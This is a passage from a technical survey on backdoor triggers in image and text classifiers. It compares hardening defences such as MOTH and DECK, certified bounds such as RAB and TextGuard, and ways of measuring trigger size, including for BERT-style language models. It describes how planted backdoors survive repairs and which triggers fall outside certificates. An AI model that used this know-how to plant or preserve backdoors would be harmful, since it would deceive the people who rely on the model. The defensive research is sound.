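Choosing the pairs carefully mainly saves time. The distance from bird to horse grew from 37 to 61 within 38 rounds and then stopped growing, while deer and horse hardly moved apart. Without the scheduler that chooses the pairs, hardening the ResNet20 network took 120 minutes instead of 30. The score was slightly higher, at +112.84%, but the network lost 2.74 points of accuracy instead of 1.18.

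Hardening a model can still take longer than training it. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) reports that MOTH took 8 minutes to harden a handwritten-digit classifier that had taken 0.9 minutes to train.

### Results on normally trained models

Tao and colleagues compared MOTH with several other methods on three CIFAR-10 networks and two house-number networks, all normally trained. Two are simpler variants of MOTH, one that spends equal time on every pair of classes and one that trains on universal triggers. Neural Cleanse repair finds the smallest trigger it can, stamps it on some correctly labelled training images, and retrains the model. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to resemble the copy internally.

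| Method | Score | Average distance | Accuracy lost (points) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 59.01 | – | – |
| MOTH | +112.88% | 123.26 | 0.91 | 66 |
| Every pair equally | +97.44% | 114.21 | 1.52 | 222 |
| Universal triggers | +66.20% | 96.55 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Universal perturbation training | +20.80% | 69.89 | 1.49 | 188 |
| Neural Cleanse repair | +7.60% | 61.33 | 1.16 | 63 |
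| NAD | −4.59% | 55.19 | 2.00 | 2 |

Scores varied widely around these averages. Across the five networks, MOTH's ranged from +55% to +190%, and universal perturbation training's from −9% to +82%.

MOTH's first place depends on which networks are in the average. On four more networks, three of them for traffic signs, the simpler method of giving every pair equal time scored +157.67% and MOTH scored +128.60%. Over all nine networks, the simpler method scored slightly higher, at about +124% compared with MOTH's +119.87%. MOTH's main advantage is speed. On German traffic signs, with 43 classes, it took 74 minutes, while the simpler method took 1,684. NAD scored +5.13% on the four extra networks, so its earlier score of −4.59% is weak evidence that it makes models easier to attack.

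### What adversarial training buys

Adversarial training can produce very long distances, but it makes the model much less accurate. With ResNet20, the average distance was nearly twice as long as with MOTH, and the model misclassified a quarter of ordinary images, compared with about a tenth after MOTH.

The trade-off looks quite different on other data:

| Network | Adversarial training: distance | Accuracy | MOTH: distance | Accuracy |
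|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 209.59 | 74.87% | 109.70 | 90.34% |
| US traffic signs, small network | 213.70 | 75.43% | 178.31 | 96.31% |
| German traffic signs | 88.51 | 90.96% | 117.30 | 95.55% |
| House numbers, ResNet32 | 78.27 | 92.94% | 160.65 | 94.49% |

Adversarial training gave the longer distance in six of the nine networks, and MOTH did in the other three. MOTH gave the higher accuracy in all nine. On house numbers and German traffic signs, MOTH was better on both measures.

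Tao and colleagues also combined the two defences by applying MOTH to the adversarially trained ResNet20. The average distance rose again, to 270.57, and accuracy fell to 74.04%. MOTH's score for this step was only +32.16%, compared with +108.62% on the normally trained version, even though the final distance was more than twice as large. Scores are therefore comparable only between defences that start from the same model.

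### Patch size and feature distance rank defences differently

*DECK* describes a second hardening method, also called DECK, which trains on changes to the whole image instead of patches. Both MOTH and DECK do well on the measure that matches their own training. The table shows versions of the same ResNet20 network:

| Version | Accuracy | Patch size | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 91.52% | 53.49 | 22.62 |
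| NAD | 91.09% | 55.80 | 22.57 |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 89.95% | 60.57 | 24.11 |
| DECK | 90.31% | 64.29 | 34.60 |
| Universal perturbation training | 90.04% | 96.00 | 23.98 |
| MOTH | 90.34% | 109.70 | 25.92 |
| Adversarial training | 74.87% | 209.59 | 32.28 |

DECK improves only modestly on the normally trained network in patch size, but it beats every other version in feature distance, including the adversarially trained one. Because feature distance is squared, DECK's 53% gain corresponds to feature changes only about 24% larger.

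The disagreement is larger for the ResNet32 house-number network. MOTH scored +190.40% by patch size, its best result on any of the nine normally trained networks, but −23.90% by feature distance. The loss is unlikely to be an artifact of DECK's search, since MOTH also scored −69.47% in a separate search for photo filters. *DECK* suggests that patches for house-number networks tend to be very small, so training on them gives little protection against changes to the whole image. That might explain a score near zero, but not why the distances shrank.

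A defender who expects stickers should choose MOTH for that network, but if the defender expects filters, using MOTH is worse than leaving the network unchanged. Averaging the two measures would hide this difference, so reporting them separately is safer. *DECK* compares this to adversarial robustness, where resistance under one norm does not guarantee resistance under another.

### Does a longer distance mean fewer successful attacks?

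*DECK* compared class distance with attack success rate across several versions of the ResNet20 network. Its own attack worked about 80% of the time on the normally trained version and more than 40% of the time after each of three repair methods. The version hardened with DECK had the lowest attack success rate and the longest class distance. An attack with photo filters showed the same tendency.

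Part of this agreement is almost automatic, because class distance is the trigger size an attack needs for a given success rate. An attack that needs larger triggers will usually succeed less often when their size is limited. The filter attack is better evidence because DECK did not train on it, but the comparison covers only one network.

Planted backdoors are a more independent test, since the attacker chose the trigger without using the defender's search. Tao and colleagues tried to repair 59 poisoned TrojAI models with 5% of the original training data. MOTH cut the average success rate of the planted triggers from almost 100% to 1%, while the best of three rival methods left it at 26.75%. Neural Cleanse repair removed only seven of the 59 backdoors. This method trains on a single trigger, and the smallest one it finds may be a natural trigger instead of the planted one.

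These results show that MOTH removes patch backdoors well, but the paper gives no class distances for the 59 models, so the results don't show that distance predicts the outcome. *DECK* comes closer to showing this. It measured feature distances in ten clean TrojAI models and separately tried to repair 34 models poisoned with photo filters. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), another method in the comparison, removes internal units that react unusually strongly to small changes in their weights.

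| Method | Feature-distance score, ten clean models | Filter backdoors removed, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| DECK | +88.81% | 34 |
| MOTH | +34.42% | 28 |
| NAD | +7.45% | 21 |
| ANP | +3.66% | 15 |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but far from conclusive.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. One house-number network had a planted Blend trigger, a faint overlay across the whole image, that worked 92.37% of the time. NAD, ANP, MOTH and DECK each cut that rate below 1%, but their feature-distance scores on a clean network of the same design were +7.54%, −0.50%, +0.54% and +61.47%, respectively. Ordinary retraining on clean images, which is not designed to lengthen any distance, also cut the success rate to 0.54%.

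Such cases occur because a planted backdoor adds a shortcut to a model, and a defence only has to remove that shortcut to make the planted trigger fail. The other distances can stay the same. Longer distances should matter more against natural triggers and against attackers who search for new triggers.

The measure used in training also matters. Tao and colleagues ran MOTH on 28 filter-poisoned TrojAI models, and it cut the attack success rate to below 3.1% in 23 of them. When they replaced patch size with a measure of how much a filter changes an image's average colours and contrast, the rate fell close to zero in 27 models and to about 10% in the other.

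### Scoring a defence with its own search

MOTH trains the model on patches found by the Neural Cleanse search and is then evaluated with the same search, so the model may have learned only to defeat that search.

Several results suggest that the gains are at least partly real. Adversarial training and universal perturbation training greatly increased the distances in the ResNet20 network without using Neural Cleanse patches, while Neural Cleanse repair, which trains on one, gained little. Training on the search's own patches is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score.

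The ABS measurements support the same conclusion. MOTH did not train the model against ABS, yet the improvement measured with ABS was even larger than with Neural Cleanse. If the model had only learned to resist Neural Cleanse, the gain with ABS should have been much smaller.

The evidence for DECK is more mixed. On the house-number network, it scored +148.35% with the separate filter search, about the same as the +142.73% from its own search. On the CIFAR-10 network, it scored only +20.42% with the filter search, compared with +52.66% from its own. The filter search covers a narrower range of changes, which may explain the lower score, but DECK's own search may also have exaggerated the improvement.

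All these searches use gradients, so they could miss the same triggers. A harder test would use a search that tries random changes to the patch, like the one in *DeBackdoor*, or one known to find smaller patches than Neural Cleanse. The score would be most convincing if it used the smallest trigger that any search finds for each pair, before and after hardening.

### Judging repair methods on clean models

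Neural Cleanse repair and NAD came last in MOTH's comparison, but they are designed to remove planted backdoors, and the models in that comparison had none. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods should have little effect on a clean model, so a score near zero is roughly what a good repair method should get.

Testing on clean models is still worthwhile, because a buyer often has to decide whether to repair a model without knowing if it is poisoned, and repair can harm a clean model. In a network for US traffic signs, repair with Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy by 14.63 points. In one CIFAR-10 network, NAD shortened class distances by an average of 25.17%. Abad and colleagues surveyed defence papers and found that most do not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. They recommend that all defence papers report this.

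For repair methods, a fairer test of trigger size would start with a poisoned model. Suppose the distance from the victim class to the target class is 55 in a clean model and 15 in a poisoned one. A repair succeeds if it restores the distance to 55, even though the model is then no more robust than an ordinary one. If it stops the planted trigger but leaves the distance at 20, the repair has failed, and measuring the planted trigger's success rate would not reveal the failure.

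### Triggers that survive a repair

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They averaged the difference between a poisoned model's internal features on images with and without the planted trigger, and took the result as the direction in which the backdoor moves the features. They then searched for small changes to each image that would move the features in that direction and produce the target class.

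The table shows the attack's success rates after poisoned CIFAR-10 models were repaired with NAD and with BAN, a newer method that retrains the model while disturbing its internal units. With ten classes, chance is about 10%.

| Planted attack | After NAD: planted trigger | After NAD: new changes | After BAN: planted trigger | After BAN: new changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92% | 63.38% | 11.73% | 80.88% |
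| WaNet | 10.37% | 68.06% | 8.58% | 81.96% |
| Blend | 7.86% | 79.11% | 9.44% | 87.48% |
| Input-Aware | 10.43% | 85.02% | 21.13% | 74.22% |

Nearly all these models look repaired under the usual test, but an attacker can still make them output the target class most of the time.

It is less clear that the attacker is using what remains of the backdoor. The search computes a separate change for every image, so it produces adversarial examples, which also work on models that never had a backdoor. In *DECK*'s tests, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network classified no images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Abad, Franch and colleagues' search uses the same limit by default. The attack in *DECK* could cause any wrong classification, which is easier than forcing a chosen one, but it shows that ordinary networks are vulnerable to changes of this size.

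Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that their changes differ from ordinary adversarial examples because the changes follow the backdoor's direction. Moving a clean image's features along that direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. But on the CIFAR-10 model with the BadNets backdoor, before any repair, an ordinary attack that ignored the direction worked about as often as theirs. They found that the planted triggers failed on clean models, but they did not run the new search on those models, so it is hard to say how much of the success in the table comes from the backdoor.

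They leave to future work the search for a single new trigger that works on many images. Class distance measures how small such a trigger can be. If the distance to the target class were still unusually short compared with a clean model after NAD or BAN, it would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor had survived.

Earlier work also suggests that defences repair models incompletely. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, modified triggers raised the attack success rate on defended models by an average of 76.94 points when the attacker could inspect the model, and by 42.95 points when the attacker could only query it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes measuring post-purification robustness, which is how well a repaired model resists attempts to bring its backdoor back.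 This measure also goes beyond the original trigger, but it doesn't give a trigger size.

### What current benchmarks report

Trigger size has not become a standard measure for comparing defences. *SoK*, the 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues, cites the anomaly index, which is calculated from trigger sizes, as an example of a less used metric, and advises researchers to avoid arbitrary metrics. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists the most common metrics for image models, which include clean accuracy, attack success rate, detection errors and computing time, but not trigger size.

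This is still true in 2026. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), which studies language models, uses attack success rate and clean accuracy as its two standard metrics. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that adds robust accuracy (the share of inputs with the trigger that the model still classifies correctly) and a combined score for the defence's overall effect. Both added metrics still depend on the trigger the researchers planted.

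One reason is probably computing time. Testing a known trigger takes one pass through the test images, while a full set of class distances needs hundreds or thousands of searches. To save time, *DECK* measured only 20 random pairs for each TrojAI model. A benchmark would also need a standard search method and measure of size. For the ResNet32 house-number network, MOTH is either a large improvement or a step backwards, depending on which are used.

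## Guaranteed lower bounds on trigger size

A certificate proves that no trigger up to a certain size, called the certified trigger size, can change the model's answer on a given input. This gives a lower limit on the minimal trigger size, while a trigger search gives an upper limit. If a search finds a 25-pixel patch that reaches the required success rate, and certificates rule out every patch of up to 10 pixels, the true minimum is between 11 and 25 pixels.

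The two limits bracket the minimum only if they apply to the same model, measure of size and kind of attack, and they rarely do. Most searches examine one ordinary network and count the pixels a patch replaces. Most certificates for images apply to a large group of specially trained networks, use the L2 norm, and assume an attacker who tampers with the training data. The difference in norms alone can prevent the limits from being useful together. Turning one black pixel white in a greyscale image is a change with an L2 norm of 1, so a certificate for sizes up to 0.5 doesn't rule out even a one-pixel patch.

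### From single inputs to a success rate

A certificate usually covers one input, while minimal trigger size depends on the share of inputs that change class. Suppose that for 15% of the victim class's images, the model's answer is correct and no trigger of size 0.5 or less can change it. A trigger that small can succeed on at most 85% of the images, so the minimal trigger size must be larger than 0.5 at a 90% threshold, but it could still be 0.5 or less at an 80% threshold.

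In general, if $c(R)$ is the share of victim-class images with a correct answer certified up to size $R$, then

$$d_\tau(a\to b) > R \quad\text{whenever}\quad c(R) > 1-\tau.$$

Papers report the same share over a whole test set as certified accuracy. Even a low certified accuracy can rule out triggers with very high success rates, if the certificate covers changes the attacker makes to the test image.

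### Noise on every training image

Certificates for images usually come from randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many randomly altered inputs so that a small deliberate change has little effect on the result. Researchers first used it against adversarial examples. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended it to backdoors by treating training and prediction as a single process and adding noise to both the training data and the test image. On a subset of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method worked in principle but had limited effectiveness.

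Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed the idea into a practical defence:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the training set, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every image in every copy.
2. Train one network on each copy.
3. Give the test image to all 1,000 networks and count their votes. Each network first adds its own fixed noise pattern to the image, because it has only learned from noisy images.

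Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share, both adjusted for the limited number of networks. If the attacker changed training image $i$ by $\delta_i$, the vote is certified as long as

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The left side is the L2 distance between the clean and poisoned training sets. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. If the two training sets are a distance $D$ apart, the noise limits how far the shares can move on this scale. The winner's share can fall, and the runner-up's can rise, by at most $D/\sigma$. The right side is the distance at which the two shares could become equal.

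All the poisoned images share this one budget. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the budget is 0.64. If the attacker puts the same trigger on $r$ images, the certified trigger size is the budget divided by $\sqrt r$:

| Poisoned training images | Certified trigger size (L2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.064 |

Weber and colleagues tested triggers with an L2 norm of 0.1, in the form of one pixel, four pixels or a faint pattern over the whole image. They started from pretrained networks and trained them further on small samples, which made it feasible to train so many. For ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs, they used 200 networks instead of 1,000. These are the results for the one-pixel trigger:

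| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy at size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 15.9% |

The last column covers only images on which the trigger had fooled an ordinary network, so its figures are lower than they would be over all test images. They are also worst-case figures. RAB classified 41.2% of these MNIST images correctly but could prove the result for only 23.5%.

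A trigger with an L2 norm of 0.1 is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it can change one greyscale pixel by 0.1, or four by 0.05 each. By comparison, the BadNets patch that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 had an L2 norm of 2.84.

More noise increases the budget but makes the networks less accurate. The number of networks also limits the budget. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, a test at the 99.9% confidence level that Weber and colleagues use can only establish that $p_A$ is at least about 0.993. For CIFAR-10, where $\sigma$ was 0.2, this caps the budget at about 0.49. If an attacker poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, the certified trigger size could be at most 0.022.

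RAB's certificate also doesn't strictly give a lower bound on minimal trigger size. It guarantees that the classifier gives an image with the trigger the same label as it would if the trigger had been absent from the training images. If the trigger is natural, both labels can be wrong. Both cases also keep the attacker's false training labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover the harm those labels do by themselves. Weber and colleagues' general theorem allows for changes to the test image too, but the certificate in their experiments covers only changes to the training images.

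### Smaller samples and joint certificates

Later defences train each network on fewer poisoned images. Bagging does this by giving each network a small random sample of the training set. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni) combines bagging with random changes to pixel values and labels. Its certificate is measured in changed pixels, so it is easier to compare with patch size than an L2 certificate.

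*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines bagging with several kinds of noise, including RAB's Gaussian noise. Its certificate has separate limits for the number of poisoned images, the change to each one, the change to its label and the change to the test image. Because the certificate covers changes to the test image, it also rules out natural triggers up to the stated size.

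Suppose an attacker adds a trigger of size 1 to 1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. RAB's networks would train on all 600 poisoned images, a total distance of $\sqrt{600}$, or about 24.5, from the clean training set. A random sample of 100 images contains one poisoned image on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. With one poisoned training image and the trigger on the test image, the total distance is only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, which takes much less noise to mask.

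Rose and Oprea tested triggers of L2 size up to 1 on a two-class version of MNIST with only ones and sevens. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned, while their method's was still above 45% at 2%. This is clear progress, but a program that always answered "one" would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, because no trigger could affect it. Certified accuracy in a two-class problem is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy on clean images.

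The size limit of 1 would be just large enough to allow the single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits. But that attack also changed the labels of the poisoned images, and the 45% figure applies only to attacks that leave labels unchanged. Certifying against false labels is harder because it requires adding noise to the labels, which are the network's only information about the correct classes. In a separate test where attackers could change training images and labels but not test images, adding label noise worked better than plain bagging only in the two-class problems.

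*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also covers changes to both the training data and the test image. One of its methods divides the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and adds noise to the test image. An attacker who adds or removes 20 training images can affect at most 20 of the networks, however large the trigger in those images. Another method limits the influence of each training image during training and adds noise to the updates. The paper combines the guarantees for training and testing using differential privacy, which measures how much one person's data can affect a published result. The experiments still use only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

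*RPP* (2026) offers another kind of certificate, which guarantees that its detector will catch a poisoned sample if the trigger's L2 size is within a certain range. The lower end of that range is the smallest trigger size the detector is guaranteed to detect, which may be larger or smaller than the smallest size at which a trigger works.

### Dividing a text into groups of words

Gaussian noise is little help with text, where the attacker inserts whole words. Adding noise to the numbers that represent each word would certify robustness to small changes in those numbers, but not to an extra word. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead limits how many classifiers any one word can affect.

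TextGuard assigns every word to one of $m$ groups using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each word into a number, so a word goes to the same group in every training and test text. With three groups, Pei and colleagues' example "good and cf solid storytelling" splits into "cf storytelling", "solid" and "and good". Each piece keeps the label of the whole text. A separate classifier trains on each group's pieces, and the classifiers vote on new texts, each using only its own group's words.

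The trigger word "cf" can affect only the first of these classifiers. In general, a trigger of $k$ distinct words can affect at most $k$ classifiers, no matter how many training texts the attacker poisons or how often they repeat a word. TextGuard also sorts the words within each group into a fixed order, so rearranging the sentence doesn't help an attacker.

Suppose nine classifiers vote 7 to 2 for "negative". A trigger of two words can change at most two votes, leaving "negative" ahead by 5 to 4. A trigger of three words could change three votes, putting "positive" ahead by 5 to 4. The certified trigger size is therefore two words.

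The exact bound depends on how the ensemble settles ties. If $M_y$ is the number of votes for the winning class $y$ and $M_c$ the number for another class $c$, the prediction is safe against any trigger of up to

$$\frac{M_y-\max_{c\neq y}\big(M_c+\mathbb{1}[y>c]\big)}{2}$$

words, rounded down. The classes are numbered, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number. The term $\mathbb{1}[y>c]$ is 1 if the winner has the higher number and would lose the tie, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the formula gives (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5 or (7 − 3)/2 = 2, so the answer is two words either way.

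With more than two classes, the rule for breaking ties can change the certified size. Suppose nine classifiers give four classes 6, 2, 1 and 0 votes. Two trigger words could tie the top two classes at 4 votes each. If ties go to the lower-numbered class, the certified size is two words when the original winner has the lower number, but only one word when it has the higher number.

### Certified results by trigger length

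Pei and colleagues tested TextGuard on HSOL, a set of short texts labelled as toxic or normal, using seven groups. The attacker tries to get normal texts classified as toxic, and the table covers only normal test texts. In the first attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that are already toxic, so every label stays correct. In the second, the attacker poisons 10% of the training texts from either class and labels them all toxic.

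| Trigger words | Certified accuracy, correct labels | Certified accuracy, false labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.93% | 76.09% |
| 1 | 64.17% | 56.20% |
| 2 | 40.02% | 32.21% |
| 3 | 15.30% | 12.32% |

With ordinary training, a single planted word and false labels reduced accuracy on texts containing the trigger to 0.08%.

These figures give a lower bound on minimal trigger size. With correct labels, at least 15.30% of normal texts keep their label against any three-word trigger, so its success rate can't exceed 84.70%. With false labels, the limit is 87.68%. At a 90% success threshold, a trigger planted in this ensemble therefore needs at least four words. These figures can't establish a higher bound, because four words could affect most of the seven classifiers.

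The guarantee is this strong partly because the trigger is fixed. The same words always affect the same groups, so Pei and colleagues tried every possible set of affected groups on the whole test set and reported the worst result. When they certified each text separately, as if the attacker could affect different groups each time, certified accuracy against two-word triggers fell from 40.02% to 33.25%.

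Certified accuracy falls as the number of false labels grows. When the attacker poisoned 30% of the training texts, it fell to 38.97% with no trigger words and 11.84% with two. The certificate still limits the additional damage from the trigger, but the classifiers have learned from many false labels.

The number of groups involves a similar trade-off. HSOL texts average about 14 words, so with seven groups each classifier gets about two. Using three groups gives each classifier more words and raises certified accuracy against one planted word with false labels from 56.20% to 60.06%, but it can't certify anything against two planted words. With three groups, certified accuracy against one word was 36.18% for film reviews and 74.98% for news articles, which are longer.

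### A gap that isn't a bracket

Pei and colleagues also built a more accurate version of TextGuard. It keeps the words in their original order, divides only suspicious words among the groups, and gives every classifier the complete test text. On clean HSOL data it is 92.39% accurate, compared with 95.41% for an ordinary classifier. However, it has no certificate, because a trigger in the test text can reach every classifier.

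They attacked this version with three-word triggers, with each word in a different group. With false labels, the attack succeeded 23.19% of the time, far below the certified limit of 87.68%. The certificate and the attack concern different ensembles, so the gap doesn't measure how loose the certificate is. A fair comparison would require a trigger search on the certified version.

### What the guarantees cost

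TextGuard takes little compute to train because it needs few classifiers. With three groups, training on three GPUs took 1.9 minutes for HSOL and 17.9 minutes for the news articles. An older method, which divides whole training texts rather than words among the groups, took 12.8 minutes and 7.1 hours. One percent of HSOL's training set is about 58 texts, and poisoning them could affect 58 groups, so the older method needs well over 100 classifiers. At this poisoning rate, its certified accuracy against a one-word trigger was 12.40%, compared with 62.32% for TextGuard.

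Image certificates take much more computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Their certificates, like RAB's, have a small chance of being wrong because they estimate the vote from a sample of networks. TextGuard trains every classifier in the vote, so its proof doesn't depend on sampling.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to language models. To use computing time more efficiently, its method searches each text for the part most likely to contain a trigger, such as a stray "mn" or "bb" in a film review.

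### Triggers outside the guarantees

An L2 certificate doesn't usefully cover triggers that make large changes to many pixels, such as strong photo filters. Warps are also a problem because, as Abad and colleagues note in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, it isn't always possible to find a distance measure under which a trigger like WaNet's is small. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds physical objects and ordinary scene features to the list of triggers that certificates miss. It also points out that some small changes should change the model's answer. A line across the top of a handwritten "1" can make it a "7", so a model that ignored every change of that size would get the altered digit wrong.

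TextGuard's certificate assumes that the attacker inserts words from a fixed list and rearranges the rest. With nine groups, it covers at most four trigger words, so it doesn't cover the five-word sentence "I watch this 3D movie", which Pei and colleagues used as a trigger in their tests. Attacks that use a grammatical structure as the trigger may delete words or add different ones each time, so the certificate doesn't cover them either. Against the more accurate version of TextGuard, such an attack succeeded on 44.20% of HSOL texts when 10% of the training set was poisoned, and on 60.63% when 30% was poisoned.

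None of these training-data certificates covers an attacker who tampers with the model itself. TextGuard's classifiers all start from BERT, a pretrained language model. If someone had poisoned BERT's weights, as Kurita and colleagues did in their experiments, every classifier in the vote could contain the same backdoor.

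## What counts as trigger size in text

TextGuard's certificates measure trigger size in words, but researchers have also used characters, tokens, insertions and several other units. None of these units works as well for text as pixel measures do for images.

An image is a fixed grid of numbers, and a trigger search can change each one slightly, for example by blending a pixel a quarter of the way towards white. Text is a sequence of separate words, so the search must insert a word such as "cf" whole.

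Language models split text into tokens and represent each token by its identity number in a list. These numbers are only labels. If "good" were token 500, "bad" 501 and "excellent" 9,000, replacing "good" with "bad" would count as a change of 1 and replacing it with "excellent" as a change of 8,500. The L0 norm avoids this problem because it only counts how many entries change, but it fails when the attacker inserts a word. Adding "cf" to the front of "the film is dull" moves every word along by one place, so a place-by-place comparison finds five changes. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, correctly counts this as one change.

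Tao and colleagues point out that insertion is the only kind of text trigger without an image counterpart, because an image normally has a fixed size. Texts vary in length, so one extra word can be a fifth of a short comment or a tiny part of a long email.

### Three kinds of text trigger

In their study of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues extend their space-and-metric scheme to text and sort published attacks into three categories. They illustrate them on one sentence, about "a fabric of complex ideas":

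| Category | Change to the sentence | Size given |
|---|---|---|
| Character | replace three letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 3 |
| Token or word | insert "cf" and "bb" | 2 |
| Token or word | add "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" | 7 |
| Token or word | add a generated sentence containing "window" and "turn" | 9 |
| Syntactic | replace "is" with "ranks" and "fabric" with "linen" | 2 |
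| Syntactic | rewrite the sentence to start with a "when" clause | none |
| Syntactic | rewrite the sentence in another style | none |

The first five sizes are L0 norms, but the first is in characters and the others are in words. The size of the generated sentence could be two words instead of nine, because only "window" and "turn" stay the same from one text to the next. The sentence about the film may also be longer than it needs to be to trigger the backdoor, because a model poisoned with a whole sentence often learns to react to only part of it.

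### Characters, tokens and words

The look-alike letters are a larger trigger than "cf" when size is measured in characters, although a reader would notice "cf" and probably miss the look-alikes. Some attacks insert characters that have no width on the screen.

Tokens are closer to what the model reads, but their number depends on how the model splits words. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, planted triggers of many lengths in the language model BERT. (This is a different team from the one behind K-arm optimisation.) Three of their triggers show how the units disagree:

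| Trigger | Characters | Tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| uw | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Linchpin | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Instrumentalist | 15 | 1 | 1 |

"Instrumentalist" is the largest trigger by characters and the smallest by tokens. A model that splits words differently could give it a different token count, so two models might differ in measured robustness only because their vocabularies differ. Shen and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of tokens in a trigger and how well it worked.

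Counting words avoids this dependence on the vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether part of a word is enough to trigger the backdoor. *BFClass* notes that harmless words can set off a backdoor if they share a piece with the trigger word. In other cases, only the whole word works. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, "uw" worked as a trigger, but its first token, "u", did not work on its own, however many times they inserted it.

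A low word count also doesn't make a trigger hard to notice. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched normally trained models for short sequences that change the answer on any input. They found the three-word trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", but *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect such ungrammatical strings. A natural-looking sentence of seven words might attract less attention.

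### Insertions and share of the text

An attacker can insert the same trigger several times, and long texts often require it. Shen and colleagues argue that the usual attack success rate is therefore misleading, because it may be close to 0% with one insertion in long texts and may reach 100% with many insertions in short ones. They propose three measures to replace it.

Effectiveness, $E$, is the smallest number of insertions that changes the model's answer on a given text to the trigger's label. Stealthiness, $S$, compares the total length of those insertions with the length of the original text:

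$$S=\frac{E\cdot l_\alpha}{l_x},$$

where $l_\alpha$ is the length of the trigger and $l_x$ the length of the text, both in characters. Despite their names, lower values of $E$ and $S$ are better for the attacker. Capability, $C$, combines the two, and higher values are better for the attacker:

$$C=\frac{1}{E\cdot S}=\frac{l_x}{E^2\,l_\alpha}.$$

Suppose "cf" flips a short review after one insertion and a long review after four:

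| Review | Length (characters) | E | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 1 | 2/100 = 2% | 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 |
| Long | 2,000 | 4 | 8/2,000 = 0.4% | 1/(4 × 0.004) = 62.5 |

The long review is four times as hard to flip as the short one when measured by number of insertions, but five times as easy when measured by share of the text. Measured by capability, it is slightly easier to flip, but only because of how the formula weighs insertions against text length. Capability stays the same if the number of insertions grows with the square root of the text's length, so a review 20 times as long would need about 4.5 insertions to match the short one. Shen and colleagues give no reason to expect this relationship.

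The same conflict appears in their experiments. With the attack of Kurita and colleagues, triggers such as "cf" needed an average of 1.00 insertions in SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and 4.03 in the much longer IMDB reviews, but their share of the text fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. On a set of long emails, the attack needed 8.85 insertions but only 1.0% of the text. An attacker would probably not consider the email trigger smaller, because it requires hiding about nine stray words.

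Averages can also rank two attacks differently by number of insertions than by share. On another set of emails, the trigger "bb" needed an average of 7.40 insertions with Shen and colleagues' attack and 9.13 with the older one, but the average shares were 16.3% and 6.5%, respectively. In any single email, inserting the same trigger more times increases its share. The order can reverse in the averages because a few very short emails can dominate $S$, or because the two attacks were tested on different emails.

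The number of insertions needed also depends on where they go, so a trigger size in words needs a rule about position. Shen and colleagues insert triggers at random places. They needed 4.38 insertions on average for one mathematical symbol that another team had planted, but placing the symbol at the start of the text worked 98.7% of the time. *BFClass* reports a similar effect in models poisoned by adding the trigger "director" to 0.5% of the training reviews. The attack success rate was 99.56% when the word always appeared in the same position and 22.85% when its position was random.

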